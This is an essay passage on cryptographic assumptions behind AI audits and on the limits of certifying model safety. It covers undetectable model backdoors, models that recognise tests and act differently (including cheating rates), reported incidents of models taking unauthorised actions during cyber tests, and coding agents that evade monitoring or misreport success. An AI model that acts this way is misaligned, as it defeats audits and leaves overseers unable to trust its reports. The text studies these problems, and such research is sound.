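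A company needs a working attack in 2026 to cheat in a 2026 audit, so a method first discovered in 2030 would not undermine the result. A later attack could still expose the model's weights if the proof hides them only from attackers with limited computing power, because a competitor can store the proof and try to extract the weights when better methods appear.

### Who gains when an assumption fails

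An efficient algorithm for LPN, the problem of finding a hidden parity from noisy examples, would let a regulator learn parities without a prover. If an assumption behind undetectable flaws failed, that could help the buyer directly. *Learning with errors* (LWE) resembles LPN but uses remainders modulo a number q instead of single bits. Each example consists of a random list of numbers a and the value of a·s + e modulo q, where s is a secret list and e is a small random error. With q = 17 and s = (3, 5), the list a = (2, 4) gives 2·3 + 4·5 = 26, which leaves remainder 9. An error of 1 changes this to 10. The task is to recover s, or just to tell such examples from random numbers.

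*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that one of the 2022 constructions relies on LWE and a continuous version of it. This construction hides the flaw even from a buyer who has all the model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues say that a defender who could find such flaws could also break standard post-quantum encryption. An efficient algorithm for LWE would therefore endanger much confidential data, but it might also let a tax authority find the taxpayers that the supplier of its model had chosen to protect.

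The authority still could not assume that its model was clean, because a seller could hide flaws another way. The 2022 work also uses digital signatures to hide a flaw from buyers who can only query the model. Secure signatures exist if one-way functions do, so this method could survive an attack on LWE.

If no one-way functions existed, that method would fail too, and so would the proof that no efficient defender can recognise triggers in arbitrary circuits. But auditors would lose the short commitments that tie a secret model to its test results, though the repairs would still work.

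In debate, a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument about prime numbers and avoid being caught because her opponent cannot factor a large number. A large quantum computer could factor it with Shor's algorithm, and the honest debater could then point to the false claim.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each with three parts, such as "x or y or not z". In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time, for some constant c above zero.

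In late October 2026, OpenAI refuted it. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time

2^O(n·log log n/√log n),

apart from a factor polynomial in the size of the input. It also counts the solutions, and it works for conditions of any fixed length, so a stronger version of the hypothesis, known as SETH, falls too. On 27 October, Anthropic posted a separate refutation, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies provided proofs in Lean. By 28 November, a more elementary proof had appeared, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

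The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Such a running time is still very far from polynomial. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent in OpenAI's bound is about 970,000 for a million variables, compared with 1 million for trying every combination. The exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, or about 10^77.

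Fortnow adds that the algorithm does not help with problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. He also points out that the consequences people derived from ETH may still be true, although ETH no longer supports them.

None of the results in the table assumes ETH. LPN could already be solved in time 2^O(n/log n), which for long secrets is faster than the new bound for 3-SAT. The results that use LPN assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists, and the refutation of ETH does not rule that out.

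However, researchers soon used the refutation to attack cryptography. kjfriedo's Slovak-language news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* reports that a group in Bochum posted a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves at the end of October. Some zero-knowledge proof systems rely on this problem being hard, so the attack matters for proofs that a committed model gave an answer. Systems that use only hash functions do not rely on that assumption.

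On 21 November, Nigel Smart posted *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which describes a similar attack on structured versions of LWE. ChatGPT wrote the attack with his prompting. The paper starts with secrets made of single bits and errors from a known, narrow range. It assumes that the theorem behind the ETH refutation is correct, and finds no realistic size at which the attack would beat existing ones.

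These algorithms are called subexponential because they take slightly less than exponential time, with exponents such as n/√log n. They do not contradict the assumption that a problem is *subexponentially hard*, which in cryptography usually means that for some constant c, possibly as small as 0.1, no attack runs in time 2^(n^c). For large n, an attack with exponent n/√log n is far slower than that.

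### The quantum algorithm for structured lattices

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and many post-quantum schemes rely on the difficulty of finding short distances between those points. Structured lattices have extra algebraic symmetry, which makes encryption faster but may help attackers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this symmetry.

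The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the result in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The algorithm applies to certain *module lattices*, which consist of k components of degree n. Its running time is

n^(poly(k)·log n),

where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For fixed k this is quasi-polynomial, much faster than any earlier attack as n grows. But the security standard ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security by increasing k. Scott Aaronson, whom Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes, accordingly considers the dependence on k crucial to the practical effect.

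With n = 256, n^(log n) is only 2^64, but the polynomial in k and the hidden constants make the actual figure much larger. CIRG estimates that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises people who already use these standards to do nothing for now. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster.

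The undetectable flaws of 2022 rely on LWE without this extra structure. Anthropic reported no better attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured lattices, and other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG counts all this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure, so buyers have less reason to hope that a breakthrough will expose planted flaws.

The algorithm also does not affect the statistical protocols, the hash-based arguments or the repairs. It would matter for an audit whose commitments or proofs used structured lattices. CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future, so such an audit would need a way to replace its cryptography.

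### The newest evidence on LPN, LWE and obfuscation

Two papers from 2026 strengthen the case for LPN. One, *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Li, May 2026), proves that an algorithm that works for a few secrets can be turned into one that works for nearly all secrets in a smaller version of the problem. For example, ignoring constants, an algorithm that solved 1% of LPN problems with 46,000-bit secrets and 10% noise would yield one that solves 90% of problems with 1,000-bit secrets and about 0.2% noise. So if no attacker can solve nearly all of the smaller problems, none can solve even a small share of the larger ones.

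In June, Aggarwal and colleagues proved that LPN with low noise is hard if two problems about error-correcting codes are both hard in the worst case. Earlier proofs of this kind covered only noise so high that the labels were almost coin tosses. The new proof covers noise rates such as 1/√n, which is 1% for a 10,000-bit secret. Hardness at low noise also implies hardness at the higher rates that matter for agnostic learning, since anyone can add noise to the examples.

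Oded Regev had already used a quantum algorithm to prove a connection between LWE and the hardest cases of lattice problems. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 29 September 2026) gave an algorithm for unstructured LWE that takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) for some ranges of q and the errors. The exponent is smaller than n only by a factor that grows extremely slowly, so the algorithm does not provide polynomial-time tests for the 2022 flaws.

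In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a claimed polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE, but within days other researchers found an error that invalidated the claim. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey from October, records a proposed repair in September 2025 and a rebuttal of two of its versions the following month.

Obfuscation relies on the most complicated assumptions. According to *Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups* (2026), Seyoon Ragavan, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan built it in 2024 by assuming that three problems are subexponentially hard. One concerns bilinear groups, which usually come from elliptic curves. The other two are variants of LPN, one using numbers from a large range instead of bits and the other using inputs with very few ones. *Praxis* (November 2026) still describes the assumptions behind obfuscation as "well-founded".

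The hardness of LPN-type problems therefore supports the claims that verifiers need provers and that defenders cannot recognise triggers in arbitrary circuits. An algorithm that solved all the variants would make learning easier and remove this basis for the claim about defenders. An algorithm for ordinary LPN might not extend to the other variants.

Quantum computers would break the bilinear-group assumption, so this construction doesn't show that a defender with a quantum computer must fail. Candidates meant to resist quantum attacks rely on newer assumptions. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (March 2026) lists one that uses a new variant of LWE together with NTRU, a structured-lattice problem. Ryan names NTRU among the problems that the new quantum algorithm could affect, so the security of this candidate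 needs to be rechecked.

New variants of LWE have a mixed record. In August 2025, *Succinct Oblivious Tensor Evaluation and Applications* showed that the adaptive LWE assumption is false for some parameters, although the attack fails for parameters where the subexponential hardness of ordinary LWE already guarantees security. Researchers have also refuted versions of "evasive LWE", an assumption used to prove the security of several candidate schemes for a related kind of encryption. The refutations removed those security proofs but did not break the schemes.

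### For and against conditional guarantees

A conditional guarantee is useful mainly because many people share the assumption. Two audit systems that use the same hash function fail under the same circumstances, so a regulator can compare them on price and speed. If each developer instead gave its own reasons for believing its model had no hidden flaws, the regulator would have to assess every case separately.

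A shared assumption is also easier to refute. Anyone who recovers a long LPN secret can show it to a sceptic, who can check it against the examples. Failed attacks are also informative if researchers report them. For this reason, CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each.

Some assumptions are harder to test. To confirm an attack on an obfuscator, a referee must first check that two programs agree on every input, which can take exponential time. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (August 2026) presents a barrier to basing a quantum form of obfuscation on assumptions that a referee can test efficiently.

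One argument against conditional guarantees is that some of the assumptions have little evidence behind them. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why people believed several conjectures about running times. One reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, which he noted was not mathematical evidence. AI models then helped refute those conjectures within a month. Proofs that tie LPN and LWE to other problems are better evidence, but those problems are also only assumed to be hard.

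Hardness assumptions can fail suddenly. *Beyond LWE* reports that in 2022 researchers broke two advanced candidates for post-quantum standards, SIKE and Rainbow. The attack on Rainbow's lowest security level took an average of 53 hours on a laptop. AI can now make the search for such attacks faster and cheaper. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a team of AI agents developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours. The attack reduced the estimated work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million.

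HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review. Its larger versions remained impractical to attack, but its designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum. The designers had known of the attack since June.

A secret attack is worse for an auditor than a public one. On 2 December, US officials said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. But an argument is sound only if the prover cannot break its cryptography, and in an audit of a frontier model the prover is a company with some of the best tools for finding such breaks. The company may know that a problem is easier than academics believe.

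A cryptographic scheme can also fail while its hardness assumption still holds. In August 2026, Olejnik and Naskrecki used AI agents to find faults in eight published constructions (*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*). One was a commitment scheme in which a sender could open the same commitment to any message. An owner who used such a scheme to commit to model weights could pass an audit with one model and later present another. In every case, the designers had made an error in how they used the hard problem, which remained as hard as before.

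CIRG recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that operators can replace a broken part quickly. Combining schemes helps only if the combination is secure whenever at least one of the schemes is, and *Beyond LWE* warns that diversity alone does not guarantee security.

Auditors can sometimes avoid a hardness assumption by doing more work. They can collect the extra human judgements that Chen and colleagues' proof needs, or question a learner directly instead of relying on a published certificate, and neither option depends on a hash function.

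No commitment can be secure against both an owner and an auditor with unlimited computing power. A short commitment protects the auditor only if the owner's computing power is limited. The owner could instead send all the weights, encrypted so that they can be decrypted in only one way. This would take at least 800 gigabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each. Breaking the encryption would then reveal the weights to the auditor, but it would not let the owner switch models.

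## From certified rates to alignment

Even if every hardness assumption behind an audit holds, the audit establishes only the claim that the parties wrote down. People who worry about a chatbot may want its owner to certify much more than an average rate of harm. Existing theorems cover some of these claims much better than others:

| Claim | What a theorem needs | Does one exist? |
|---|---|---|
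| Harmful outputs are below 1% on these inputs | Random inputs, a fixed model and a fixed rule for harm | Yes |
| Harmful outputs are below one in a million on these inputs | The same, and about 3 million judgements by the auditor | Yes, but the owner's help saves little |
| The same rate holds after deployment | A bound on how far real use differs from the test inputs | Only if someone else supplies the bound |
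| The model is not pursuing a hidden aim | A definition of such an aim that a verifier can check | No |

The spot checks described earlier can certify a rate of around 1% with several hundred judgements from the auditor.

### Very rare failures

At a rate of one harmful answer in a million, a chatbot that gives a billion answers a day would give 1,000 harmful ones daily, so a regulator has good reason to ask for rates this low. If the true rate is p, then n random outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 outputs, all of them harmless, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million. If checking each output takes three minutes, that is 150,000 hours, or a year's work for 75 people.

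In the earlier audits, the owner could take over most of this work because a dishonest owner had to mislabel a noticeable share of the outputs. Here, a dishonest owner can mislabel a much smaller share. Suppose the owner judges 300 million outputs and reports that all of them are harmless. If the true rate is one in a million, the owner has to mislabel only about 300. An auditor who rechecks 600 random entries has a 0.06% chance of finding one of these. To find one with 95% confidence, the auditor has to recheck about 3 million entries, as many as without the owner's help. A longer list would make no difference, because wrong entries would still make up one in a million. This agrees with the lower bound that Couteau and colleagues proved, which states that the number of outputs the auditor must judge grows at least in proportion to 1/g.

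An owner can prove that a failure exists by showing it, but cannot prove in the same way that there are none. An owner who wants to hide failures will not reveal them. A rival with an incentive to find failures, like the second debater in a debate, might reveal them, but only if it can find them.

The auditor could also sample only where failures are likely. If all of a chatbot's failures occur in the 0.1% of conversations that mention explosives, about 3,000 harmless outputs from those conversations are enough to show that the overall failure rate is below one in a million. But the auditor would first have to know that the other 99.9% contain no failures, which is another claim about rare events that takes about 3 million samples to check.

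Reliable automatic scans can check far more outputs than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

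Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that is the true rate only if the scan missed nothing. The scan found all four known incidents, which is weak evidence that it missed no others. A scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to detect than the unknown ones, since an earlier search had already found them.

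As an alternative to sampling, self-correction can reduce errors to a few in 100 million, but only if the true labels follow a rule such as a parity. Another option is to use a filter to block dangerous requests before they reach the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a cryptographic assumption, for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

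### Tests that a model can recognise

A rate of harm also depends on the inputs. Anthropic's first search found one incident per 47,000 transcripts from tests in which the models might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%) of a different cybersecurity test, conducted by AISI. These figures count different things, and neither measures the rate of harm in ordinary use.

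The problem is worse if a model can tell tests from use. Imagine a chatbot that never produces harmful output in conversations that look like tests but produces it in 5% of others. An auditor could correctly certify that its rate of harm on the test inputs is below 1%. The certificate would remain true after deployment, but it would give no information about the rate of harm in real conversations.

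The earlier bound for generated data doesn't help here, because it lets the rate of harm differ by up to τ, the largest gap in any event's probability between test inputs and real ones. Suppose a model classifies 90% of test conversations as tests, but only 10% of real ones. The probability that it classifies a conversation as a test then differs by 80 percentage points, so τ is at least 0.8. A certified harm rate of 1% would be compatible with a rate of 81% in use.

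Current models often consider this possibility. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

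The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use. Considering a possibility is different from concluding that it is true, and the figure covers only one test. If the model also considered whether it was being tested in 96% of real conversations, that would not distinguish them from tests. Models can also be wrong about whether they are being tested. In the four incidents that Anthropic described, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

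There is some evidence that recognising a test changes what models do:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. An audit with a limit of 10% could therefore pass or fail Fable 5.2 because of one sentence in the prompt. peralice calls the findings very tentative.
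- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. The six models they studied at OpenAI all did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

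An auditor therefore can't just add a safety margin to a test result, because the direction of the error may vary from one test to another. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the published assessment of Mythos 5.2, arguing that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect of test awareness was or whether it made the model look safer or less safe. Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

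The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. A certificate for the test runs would be equally valid in both cases.

### Certifying real use after the fact

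An auditor can avoid the problem of recognisable tests by sampling past conversations with real users. At the end of each month, the owner would commit to a log of all the chatbot's conversations, and a public lottery would then select some of them. The model could not have behaved better in the selected conversations than in the others, because nobody knew which would be selected when it answered. Users could check that the log contained their own conversations, and the cryptographic proofs described earlier could show that the committed model wrote the answers.

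*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) measured rates in real use, though without such proofs. About 2% of the 8,600 coding-agent sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. The sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, but the rates may differ for other users. The sessions came from one public dataset and from the coding agents at Zhang's own organisation, Transluce.

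An audit of past conversations finds harm only after it has occurred, and it requires an auditor to read private conversations. It certifies only the past, so extending the result to next month requires assuming that the users and the model will behave as before. Couteau and colleagues stress that any change to the model or to the rule for harm requires a new certificate. Even an unchanged model could behave well and pass every monthly audit until a certain date, or until it gained access to a certain system.

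### Hidden aims

Suppose two models would give identical answers to every question an auditor will ever ask, but one is honest and the other would sabotage its owner's work if it became sure that nobody was watching. A protocol that relies only on the models' answers must treat them alike, so if it accepts the honest model, as completeness requires, it also accepts the other. A theorem about hidden aims therefore cannot rest on those answers alone.

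Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings because a system that can deceive people and recognise tests could appear harmless to evaluators and act differently once in use. Such access may provide useful evidence, but a proof would also need a definition of which weights or internal states amount to pursuing an aim, and nobody has a definition that covers large language models. Even a precise definition might not be enough. The undetectable flaws constructed in 2022 show that, if learning with errors (LWE) is hard, a trainer can hide some well-defined faults from everyone who inspects the weights.

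A developer can avoid the question by asking for proofs about a model's work instead of its aims. If a model has to prove every answer to a sound verifier, a wrong answer is unlikely to pass, whatever the model's aims are. The same is true of debate and single-prover protocols for tasks that depend on human judgement, as long as their conditions hold. A model with a hidden aim could still refuse to answer, or choose a correct answer that served its aim. For example, if a user asks for any program that sorts a list, a correct program might also send the list to a stranger. The proof would exclude that program only if the specification ruled out sending the list.

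### What counts as harm

The parties supply the rule that classifies an output as harmful, and the protocol cannot show whether that rule is the right one. Suppose 0.4% of a chatbot's answers encourage violence and another 2% give dangerous medical advice. The owner can prove that harmful outputs are below 1% if the rule covers only violence, but the same claim is false if the rule also covers medical advice.

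Choosing how to measure a violation is also a value judgement, as Couteau and colleagues point out about fairness. Suppose one lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, while another approves 6% and 2%. The gap is 10 percentage points for the first lender and 4 for the second, so the second looks fairer. But group B's approval rate is 83% of group A's at the first lender and 33% at the second, so by this measure the first looks fairer. A regulator who sets a limit has to choose between these measures, and an auditor can certify either one.

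The rule also applies to only one record at a time. A coding assistant could split a security hole across two changes to a program, and a judge who saw the changes separately might pass both. The owner and the auditor could make each record longer, for instance a month of work instead of a single change, but each judgement would then take much longer and the auditor would have fewer independent records to sample.

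### Do formal guarantees have a role in AI safety?

Optimists point out that soundness doesn't depend on the prover's motives. Most other evidence about a model's safety becomes weaker if the model is trying to mislead its evaluators, but a sound proof doesn't. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues made the broader case for such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

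For example, suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir that overflows when the water is 10 metres deep. According to the world model, water flows in at no more than 50 cubic metres a second, and the gates can release 80. The specification is that the water stays below 10 metres. The verifier accepts a plan only with a proof that the gates will be fully open whenever the water is above 9 metres. In the world model, the water then falls whenever it is above 9 metres, so it never reaches 10. As long as the world model is right, no acceptable plan can flood the valley, whatever the AI system's goal.

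In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof is about symbols rather than the physical world, where the dangers are. If a storm brings 90 cubic metres a second or a gate jams, the reservoir can overflow even though the proof is correct. Dickson argued that for the threats that worry people most, nobody can build an accurate enough world model or collect the data it would need. Proving that a new protein is harmless, for instance, would take a reliable model of the human body. He also pointed out that the recipient of such a proof cannot check it just by reading it, because someone has to inspect the actual machine to see whether it matches the description.

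Nora Ammann, who worked on the framework with Dalrymple and Skalse, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the guarantees hold relative to an explicit model of the world and were never meant to provide certainty about the world itself. Engineers already rely on such models when they design bridges and aircraft. Her defence is reasonable for reservoirs and power grids, where people have tested the models for decades. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has a comparable model of what millions of users will do with its answers.

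Since 2024, AI systems have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs, including one that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Finding a proof is therefore less of an obstacle than it was when Dickson wrote. But better proof search does not make a world model more accurate, so Dickson's main objection still stands.

The statistical protocols avoid part of this objection because they sample from real use and don't need a world model. A statistical audit of a reservoir would record how often the water got too high, but it would need a very long record to rule out a flood that occurs once in 1,000 years. A proof based on a good world model covers every storm within the stated limits. Sampling therefore suits common failures, even in settings that nobody can model well, while a proof can cover rare failures if engineers understand the setting. Neither method suits the rare failures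 of a general-purpose AI system, which are too rare to sample easily and happen in settings that engineers don't understand well enough to model.

### How evaluators judge such claims now

In practice, developers argue that their models are safe by combining many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm of their own accord. One of its eight main claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and Anthropic's own alignment tests. Each alone suggests only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

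How much the four lines of evidence show together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each is five times as likely to appear if the model is aligned as if it isn't. If the four are independent, they reduce the odds that the model is misaligned by a factor of 625. If all four would fail whenever a model recognised tests, the factor could be as low as five. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

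Anthropic also raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes. Neither rating comes with a stated probability that could be checked against a later count of incidents.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect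 a higher risk.

This last doubt is about soundness. A developer with safe models can write a report that concludes the risk is low, which corresponds to completeness. The report is convincing only if a developer with dangerous models would probably have failed to produce a similar one. In an interactive proof, a theorem bounds the probability that a false claim passes. Jurkovic and colleagues had to estimate that probability from a document the developer wrote, and they could not reliably bound it.

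Existing protocols could certify parts of such a report. Anthropic could prove, for instance, what share of its internal sessions its monitors covered last month, or how often the monitors caught planted misbehaviour in a fixed set of transcripts. An evaluator would still have to judge whether the planted cases resembled what a misaligned model would do.

Secrecy makes claims harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic gave METR extensive confidential data on how much AI was speeding up its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's account of it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's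 July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Zero-knowledge proofs could keep such data secret, but they require an exact statement to prove. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.
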